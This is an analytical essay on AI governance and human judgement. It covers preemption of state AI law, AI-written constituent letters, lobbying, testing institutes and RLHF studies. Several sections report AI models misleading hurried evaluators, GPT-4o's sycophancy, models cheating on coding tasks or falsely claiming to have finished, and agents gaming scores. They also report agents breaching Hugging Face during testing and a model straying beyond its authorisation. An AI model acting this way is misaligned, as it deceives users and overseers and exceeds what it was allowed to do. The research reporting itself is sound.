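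The Senate corrected the House's decision 40 days later. First, 260 state legislators from both parties and all 50 states opposed the ban in a letter dated 3 June, and a poll of 1,022 voters found 59% against it, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by tying it to federal money for broadband. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic, to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws. That deal collapsed, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

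The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the ban on state AI laws suggests more agreement than there was. According to Inside Privacy, only Thom Tillis voted against removal, so Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision. Senators who expect to lose often join the winning side. Axios (2025) reports that Republicans opposed the ban for two reasons. Senators valued their states' AI laws, and the ban put popular internet grants at risk, though the second reason had little to do with AI. The Senate reached a decision most voters seem to have wanted, but partly for reasons that wouldn't protect every good AI law.

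Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) names Microsoft, Meta and two White House advisers among those who made the ban on state AI laws a top priority. After the ban failed, the administration pursued the same goal by other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a proposed national framework in March 2026, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

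The argument in Congress has become more precise, though. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced, would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan now wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal ones. Members are debating which state laws should survive and why. Few of them could have had that debate over the earlier two-page clause, which some hadn't seen. The embarrassment of 2025 plausibly helped make the argument more precise.

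### Letters that constituents didn't write

Legislators also need to know what voters want. Kreps and Kriner (2023) argue in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that letters help because they come from people who care strongly about an issue, whereas polls include many who have barely thought about it. Like Piedrahita and colleagues, they worry that AI-written letters will mislead officials.

They tested this in 2020, well before ChatGPT. They wrote advocacy letters on six issues and used them to prompt GPT-3, an early language model, to write hundreds more. They then sent about 35,000 emails, some written by people and some by GPT-3, to roughly 7,200 state legislators, and compared how often each kind got a reply. If legislators or their staff could spot the machine-written letters, they should have replied to fewer of those.

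On three issues, the difference in reply rates between letters written by GPT-3 and letters written by people was too small to distinguish from chance. On the other three, legislators replied to fewer of the GPT-3 letters, but the gap averaged only about two percentage points. The legislators knew nothing about who had written the letters and had little to judge them by except the text. GPT-3 wrote much worse than current models do, so the gap would probably be smaller now.

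A reply is weak evidence of influence, however. Many offices answer almost any polite letter, and an aide may send a standard response without recording the writer's opinion. The experiment shows that machine-written letters get past the first reader, but not that they changed legislators' views of what voters wanted, let alone their votes. To test whether letters change those views, researchers could send different offices different numbers of letters and then ask legislators to estimate local opinion, though this would mean misleading elected officials about a real issue.

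People can flood a government with fake opinions without using AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecoms, asked the public about repealing its "net neutrality" rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted 8.5 million in favour of repeal, many in the names of real people who hadn't consented. A 19-year-old student had submitted over 7.7 million opposing repeal, using software to make up names.

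The investigators published their findings in 2021, more than three years after the commission repealed the rules. The commission said it paid attention to legal arguments rather than the number of comments, so the fake comments may not have affected its decision. But if officials guard against fake comments by ignoring how many people write in, honest commenters lose influence too.

Investigators can often spot fake letters when millions of them repeat the same few paragraphs, but a language model can write each one differently. Identity checks would still catch invented names but would miss real people who let an AI system write for them.

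AI might also help officials handle their workload. Caputo describes how changing one number in a US air pollution limit recently took three years and drew 700,000 comments. At one minute each, reading them would take one official nearly six years of full-time work. A language model could quickly group the comments and pick out new arguments. Officials would then need to check a random sample by hand, because the model might drop an unusual comment that mattered.

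### An official report with invented references

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited one of his colleagues with a book outside her field. That book and several other sources didn't exist, and the report attributed an invented quotation to a judge.

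In October, Deloitte issued a corrected report disclosing that it had used a version of GPT-4o, and it repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but if removing the references didn't affect the conclusions, either other evidence supported them or Deloitte hadn't relied on evidence for them.

AI's role is clearer in this case than in the others here, because language models are well known for inventing plausible references. The model wrote the errors, but Deloitte's staff and the officials who received the report didn't catch them, though any of them could have found the problem by looking up the book. Marcoccia and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments, where people confidently gave wrong answers because an AI system had supplied them.

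An outsider who knew the subject caught the mistake within about three months because he recognised his colleague's name and knew what she worked on. A reader with only general knowledge could not have done this. Without people like him, checking would have to be more systematic. Software can now check whether a cited book exists, so invented references may become rare in official documents. Checking automatically whether a real source supports the claim citing it is much harder, and the broadcasters' audit found that AI assistants often get this wrong.

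The case is about government use of AI rather than AI policy, so it bears on the argument indirectly. Officials who decide how to regulate AI also commission reports from consultants. If those reports contain the same kind of error, an official could unknowingly cite a non-existent study of a safety test.

### Who pays to explain an AI law

Legislators get much of their information from people who want a particular outcome. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down.

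Some opponents, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, said software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people might misuse their models. Wiener called this false. The bill's perjury provision applied to developers who knowingly lied to the state about their safety measures. Opponents also warned that the shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI, in which developers release models for anyone to download and run. Legislators amended the bill so that developers only had to be able to shut down copies they still controlled.

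The supporters' reassurances were also open to dispute. They described the bill as light-touch, but it required developers to take "reasonable care", and nobody could be sure how a court would apply that standard to a new technology. A small company that built on someone else's model might have had reason to worry about its legal position, even if the jail claim was wrong.

Legislators seem to have coped fairly well. They removed the perjury provision, made other changes that critics had asked for, and passed the bill by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it. He argued that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where people used them. That is a real policy argument that doesn't depend on the claim about jail. Lobbying may still have influenced him, but we can't tell from his stated reasons.

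The disputed claims came from investors, companies and campaigners using ordinary methods, and AI had no obvious part in spreading them. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a narrower law by the same senator. One's opinion of SB 1047 determines whether this looks like correcting a mistake or weakening a good bill.

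By 2026 the argument had moved into national elections, where two networks of super PACs took opposite sides on AI regulation. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give the money to candidates. This account comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two races involving one of the networks, Leading the Future, were still undecided.

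| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Backers include | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei | The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 | 41 |

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's 59%, but these rates are weak evidence of which side persuaded more voters. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. A donor might still benefit from supporting such candidates, because a new member of Congress may be more willing to take its calls.

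The most expensive single contest doesn't show that money decides elections either. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. In November, a group linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. That is hard to reconcile with 41 wins out of 48 unless the two counts cover different groups or races.

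Voters' dislike of AI seems to have limited the effect of the super PACs' spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says the super PACs changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) says both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

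*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Several winning candidates had campaigned against data centres. These results show that wealthy companies can't simply buy the public's opinion of AI, but not that voters understood the policies on offer. A voter who is angry about a data centre being built near her home may not have a view on whether the government should test models before release, so a new Congress could easily overestimate its mandate.

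Both networks also get much of their money from people with a stake in AI companies. Anthropic might benefit from stricter rules, since it already does much of what they would require, and its competitors might benefit from looser ones. That doesn't make either side wrong, but a legislator who hears from both may think she has heard from everyone when she has heard from only two parts of the same industry.

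### Learning about a model from its maker

Legislators and officials depend on developers for much of what they know about particular models. Only the developer has the full test results, knows what data went into training, and can see how people use the model. Bartlett's 1963 complaint applies almost unchanged.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their main models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14. Companies tended to publish least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

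Some of the fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition used new questions and added companies that disclose little, so the averages aren't fully comparable. But several companies from the earlier edition also scored much lower, which is harder to attribute to these changes. If disclosure has fallen, outside experts may be less able to judge AI than before, even though they have lost no skill.

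The gap between IBM and xAI suggests that secrecy is partly a choice. A company can have good reasons for it, such as stopping criminals from learning how to get around a safeguard, or bad ones, and an outsider usually can't tell which. A regulator could tell if it had the right to see confidential documents and staff who understood them.

Disclosure is also limited by what developers know. Prospect quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as saying that developers don't understand how their own creations work. In 2008 and 2013, somebody inside the banks and intelligence agencies knew the answers to the questions legislators failed to ask. With AI, a developer could answer every question honestly and still leave officials without the information they need. More research would help provide it.

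### Building the capacity to check

Governments have also gained capacity to test AI. In November 2023, Britain set up a public body, now called the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. Its technical staff run their own experiments instead of relying on what developers report. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the institute said it had tested more than 30 models. Models could complete about a tenth of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and about half by 2025.

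Its staff also tried to get round the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with dangerous requests. They succeeded with every system they tested, but it was getting harder. An expert needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Officials can see from these results that safeguards are improving but still fail, which would be difficult to learn from developers' own announcements.

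No British official could have produced such figures before 2023, so governance capacity increased while AI use was growing fast. This is evidence against the claim that governments are losing this capacity everywhere. The institute might still be falling behind if models improve faster than its tests. Its cybersecurity results are weak evidence of this, because a test becomes less informative once models can do most of it, and the staff then have to build a harder one.

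The institute can't stop a company from releasing a model, and companies give it access voluntarily. A developer that disliked the institute's findings could stop cooperating, although that would attract attention. British ministers may therefore understand a problem well without being able to do much about it.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks, since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from developers, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require changes. It can also restrict a model or order it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

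Britain has done more on one of Bovens's two conditions of accountability, understanding what developers do, and the EU has done more on the other, the power to impose consequences. The Commission could order an evaluation, but there is a shortage of people who can design one well enough to find the problem. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so nobody will be able to judge the results for some time.

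In November 2026 more than two dozen US House members from both parties took a smaller step by forming an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, members plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. This could get information to legislators within days instead of the 18 months that some Office of Technology Assessment reports took. But if the most useful contacts work for the company whose system failed, Congress will again get its advice from the people it is supposed to check.

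## Experiments on people who judge AI outputs

Besides influencing AI through government, people shape it by rating models' answers. Developers train models partly on these ratings, so raters' mistakes can become part of how a model behaves. Experiments on these ratings are the most direct evidence that poor judgement can produce worse-aligned systems.

### How a rating becomes a habit

Human feedback training usually works as follows:

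1. A model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score.
3. The main model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs far more ratings than people could provide, so developers use a reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between answers that are correct, answers that look correct to a person in a hurry, and answers that look correct to the reward model. Training directly rewards only the last kind.

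Suppose a user says that a test has proved her company's chatbot safe, and asks whether she is right. She isn't, because the test covered only a few situations. One answer agrees with her and another explains the problem. If judges prefer the agreeable answer a share p of the time, then in the standard version of this method, training that runs to completion has this effect:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

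Here β is how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. If p is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58, so a model that agreed half the time before training would agree about 98% of the time after it. These numbers are made up, but they show how a mild bias among judges can lead a model to behave that way almost always.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Sharma and others of ratings that Anthropic had collected. Human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful and more likely to agree with the user.

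### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short computer program. For 250 questions on each task, the researchers asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

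Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to the reading task and had three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of training scores | Judgements that were wrong, before | After | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
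| Reading, general reward model | 41% | 48% | 47% | 70% |
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 43% | 59% | 41% | 65% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31% | 46% | 30% | 48% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after it was trained, though the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the reading task, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they don't seem to have become lazy. The trained model's invented evidence was more believable, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often.

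The experiment has a serious flaw, though. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short during training that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage at all. A model that lacks the information to answer correctly can raise its score only by sounding more convincing.

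Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it hadn't improved. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy didn't return, so the result seems to depend on details of the set-up.

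Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They said that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that real raters don't have time to read long sources. The point about raters is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a developer would train a model to answer questions about text the model hadn't seen.

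Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part of the study with human evaluators, so that part remains good evidence that people in a hurry accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound right. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a model. The programming result may be more reliable, since the critics would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of it. But the training scores for that task came from two simple automatic tests chosen to imitate the evaluators.

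More recent studies help explain why people misjudge answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, which can hide factual errors. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers of eleven languages judged 179 pieces of AI reasoning with the correct answer in front of them. They agreed with the AI judges about whether the model had got the answer right, but not about how it had gone wrong. This matters because a developer needs to know why a model failed in order to fix it. Some of the disagreement may reflect individual differences, since the study had only one person per language.

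### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward misleading answers. They say this has already happened in real products, where the feedback came from users instead of hired raters. The best-documented case is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with its written rules. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and changes to the model's memory and data had each looked like an improvement alone, but together weakened the main signal that had been keeping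 sycophancy in check.

The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's usual tests looked good because none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the preference that had distorted the training also distorted the trial's results.

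Some of OpenAI's expert testers said an updated model felt slightly off, but the measurements were favourable. The company released the update and later said this was the wrong call.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

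Users' ratings helped cause the problem, and the testers' judgement could have prevented it if OpenAI had given it more weight. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. OpenAI could reverse the update within days because the fault was obvious and the old version was still available. A subtler fault might have lasted much longer. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users rated some potentially harmful conversations highly, which suggests that the underlying problem is not specific to OpenAI.

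### What flattering answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people rate flattering answers and how those answers affect them. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did, on average. The models also sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which someone had asked whether they were in the wrong and other users had decided that they were.

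They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these disputes and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system set up to be either flattering or critical.

People rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same source again. Those who discussed a real conflict with the flattering system rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In one of the experiments on imagined disputes, the researchers told some people that a human had written the answer. This made people trust the answer more, but did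 not significantly change how much flattery affected their view of the dispute.

The experiments had no group that got neutral answers, because people tended to read those as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Nobody could check who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct. But in the imagined disputes, most outsiders thought the person was wrong, and flattery moved people away from that view.

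These results come close to showing a feedback loop. People rate flattering answers higher, developers may train on those ratings, and the resulting models make people less likely to notice their own mistakes. But we lack evidence that people become worse at rating other answers right after talking to a flattering model. An experimenter could test this in an afternoon by having both groups rate the same answers, some of them wrong.

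### Giving judges help, or replacing them

One way to get better ratings is to give human judges an AI assistant. It might list possible faults in an answer, write tests for a program, or break a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and the judge chooses between them. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges chose the correct answer more often this way, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. This result is encouraging after the persuasion experiments, in which people usually heard only one side. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested these aids on the subtle errors that mislead people, where judges need the most help.

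Another approach is to write down principles and have an AI judge apply them, as Anthropic did in a 2022 method called constitutional AI. An AI judge doesn't get tired, and outsiders can criticise the principles if the developer publishes them. But someone still has to make sure the model follows the principles. OpenAI's written rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the April update.

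AI judges also make mistakes. *UQ* (2025) gave models questions that nobody had yet answered and used AI systems to screen the results. Answers to 144 questions passed. Human experts checked 91 of these questions and found that most of the models' answers were wrong. They accepted at least four answers from the best model, OpenAI's o3-pro. Models have since improved a great deal at answering hard questions, and probably at checking answers too, so current systems may do much better.

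Developers can avoid relying on fallible judges when a computer can check the answer, as with many problems in mathematics and programming. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. Human ratings may therefore do the most harm when developers use them in place of a better available measure.

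A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, though. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three small models. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. Larger models may do better, but a developer who rewards only the final answer can't tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Models can also try to pass a check without doing the task. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of its attempts.

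### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that AI agents can do some alignment research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, ten known problems to work on, including sycophancy, deception and privacy violations. (Wen also led the 2024 study of human evaluators.)

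Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and received a score on several public tests. It then tried to improve the method for up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one test for each problem from the agents. The top-scoring methods improved the models' results on all ten hidden tests.

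Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help them. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see their results and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Even so, if agents can cheaply try hundreds of reasonable ideas, a shortage of expert time may matter less for problems like these.

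The team also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise its score on this same audit, so the result probably overstates how well aligned the early version became in other respects.

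Humans chose the ten problems and approved the tests, and the agents can't work on a problem that nobody has thought to measure. If OpenAI had used such agents in April 2025, the agents would have had no sycophancy score to improve, because OpenAI's release process didn't include one. The agents also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by luck. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts.

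### Who checks the checkers

All these methods leave some judgement to people, but they change who judges and when. Someone must write the principles, decide whether an AI critic is reliable, or choose what a test should measure. This can be an improvement, because a few specialists who spend months on a test will probably make fewer mistakes than a freelancer with three minutes. But the specialists' mistakes affect every model that developers train or assess with that test, and fewer people are in a position to notice them.

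Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, think the hardest judgement is the final one, whether all the evidence together shows that a model is safe. No computer can check that decision, and experts may disagree about it. The decision is harder because different pieces of evidence can share a weakness. Suppose a developer runs three tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1% if the tests are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. AI agents built on the same model are especially likely to share assumptions.

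They also argue that when AI systems train on human approval, the errors that remain will be those reviewers are least likely to catch. This doesn't necessarily leave more errors overall. Suppose human researchers make 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Reviewers miss 17 errors. If an AI system makes only the 10 subtle errors, they miss eight. They miss a much larger share of the AI system's errors, but fewer errors remain in the finished work. More errors get through if AI systems make more subtle errors than people do, or if reviewers who rarely find anything stop looking carefully. Bowkis and colleagues give some reasons to expect more subtle errors, such as AI systems making kinds of mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for.

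In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose errors like these. Developers corrected GPT-4o in much the same way, after releasing it and seeing what happened. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this would be a terrible way to discover that a much more powerful model was dangerous.

### Whether the judges have become worse

These studies show that people make mistakes when they judge AI outputs, but not that they make more mistakes than they used to. In the study by Wen and colleagues, training changed the AI's answers and not the evaluators, although the researchers say it weakened people's ability to evaluate. If their result is sound, it shows a relative shortfall, because the same people faced a harder task. The flattery experiments come closer to showing a decline, since a conversation changed how people judged their own behaviour. But the researchers measured this change straight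 afterwards, and it may not have lasted.

We also don't know how much a decline in raters' judgment would affect the models they help train. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different abilities. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on ratings from stronger and weaker judges, or from the same judges before and after a year of heavy AI use, and comparing the copies on questions with known answers. If the copies did equally well, a decline in raters' judgment would matter much less for alignment than the argument assumes.

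The formula for human feedback training suggests that the effect of a decline in judgement would depend on how hard the questions were. With β still at 0.1 and a model that starts out giving the wrong answer half the time, the trained model almost never gives the wrong answer if judges prefer it 10% or even 30% of the time. But if their preference for it rises from 40% to 60%, the model goes from giving the wrong answer about 2% of the time to about 98%. A modest decline in judgement could therefore do almost no harm on easy questions and reverse what a model learns on questions where judges are already close to guessing. In the reading task, with three minutes per answer, judges were already that close before any training.

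## How governance decisions reach the alignment of systems

Executives, officials and legislators choose what counts as safe, approve or refuse releases, decide how much time and money alignment work gets, and find and correct failures. If they did these things badly, AI systems could end up worse aligned even if every rater did a perfect job. The events of 2026 offer some evidence on whether this happens, though most are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on a model.

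### Choosing what counts as safe

Developers need some definition of safety before they can train or test for it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* recommends thresholds at which a model's abilities would trigger stricter safety rules. In 2026, developers mostly wrote such thresholds themselves.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In the February version, a model reached the threshold if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI's abilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the pace of improvement, because they may still have to wait for computing power. In April, Anthropic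 (2026) said it meant the improvement in AI's abilities, which is probably harder to reach. Outsiders could prompt this small change only because the company publishes its policy.

Experts can also find it hard to apply a threshold they wrote. In February Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached an earlier threshold for AI research. But it said that confidently ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work. This looks like a relative shortfall, since the judgement had become harder and the staff had presumably not become worse at it.

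The US government took a small part in defining safety on 29 September, when President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page accord, in which the companies agree to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent them from hacking. The emphasis on hacking plausibly reflects the Hugging Face breach that July. A standard written in response to one failure can easily miss others. For example, a company could stop its model from ever hacking and still have a model that flatters its users.

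In June OpenAI had argued, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, for democratic decisions informed by a robust understanding of what frontier models can do. Under the accord, the companies set the safety standards themselves. That may be sensible if nobody else understands the models well enough, but it means that what society wants affects the definition of safety only as far as the companies choose to consult it.

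### Approving or refusing release

Weaker judgement could let more unsafe systems through. Suppose developers propose 1,000 systems, 200 of them unsafe, and reviewers wrongly reject 10% of the safe ones. The table compares reviewers who catch 90% of the unsafe systems with reviewers who catch 60%.

| Step | Reviewers catch 90% | Reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems approved | 200 × 10% = 20 | 200 × 40% = 80 |
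| Safe systems approved | 800 × 90% = 720 | 800 × 90% = 720 |
| All systems approved | 740 | 800 |
| Unsafe share of approved systems | 20 / 740 = 2.7% | 80 / 800 = 10% |

If reviewers miss 40% of unsafe systems instead of 10%, detection falls by a third, but the share of approved systems that are unsafe almost quadruples. Although these numbers are invented, the pattern doesn't depend much on how many systems are unsafe to begin with. If only 5% were, the unsafe share of approved systems would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%, again about fourfold.

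The result also depends on what developers do after a refusal. Suppose a developer keeps resubmitting an unsafe system with superficial changes, and each review is independent of the last. Over three reviews, the developer has a 27% chance of getting the system approved if reviewers catch 90% of unsafe systems, and a 78% chance if they catch 60%.

Blocking a system's release keeps it from the public but doesn't make it better aligned. Alignment improves only if the developer repairs the fault, or builds later systems more carefully to avoid being blocked again. OpenAI may have made such a repair when it replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorisation. But the successor showed more signs of recognising tests, so outsiders can't easily tell how much OpenAI repaired the behaviour and how much the model got better at passing tests.

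Anthropic has held models back too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, cites Amodei's claim that the company withheld its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches describes this as a hold on some newer models while Anthropic improves its misuse-detection software. Such software makes a model safer to release but doesn't change the model's alignment.

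A review before release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so even a perfect release review wouldn't have prevented the break-in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay published on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants developers to assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. Authorities could stop any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. But they would have to judge a model before it was finished, which is probably harder than judging a finished one.

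### Time and money under competition

Alignment research takes staff, computing power and time, and a developer that devotes them to alignment may fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) included a promise to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The February 2026 version replaced this promise with narrower ones.

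Under the new version, Anthropic would delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It would end the delay once it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or once it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay if it couldn't yet make a strong safety argument but had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could. It made no promise to delay if a careless competitor was close behind, when it would be under the most pressure to compromise on safety.

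Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. That could well be true, but it depends on how far ahead a company is and how careful its rivals are, and Anthropic accepted that it often wouldn't have enough information to know. Outsiders usually know even less, so they would struggle to tell a company that had good reason to continue from one that was using its competitors as an excuse.

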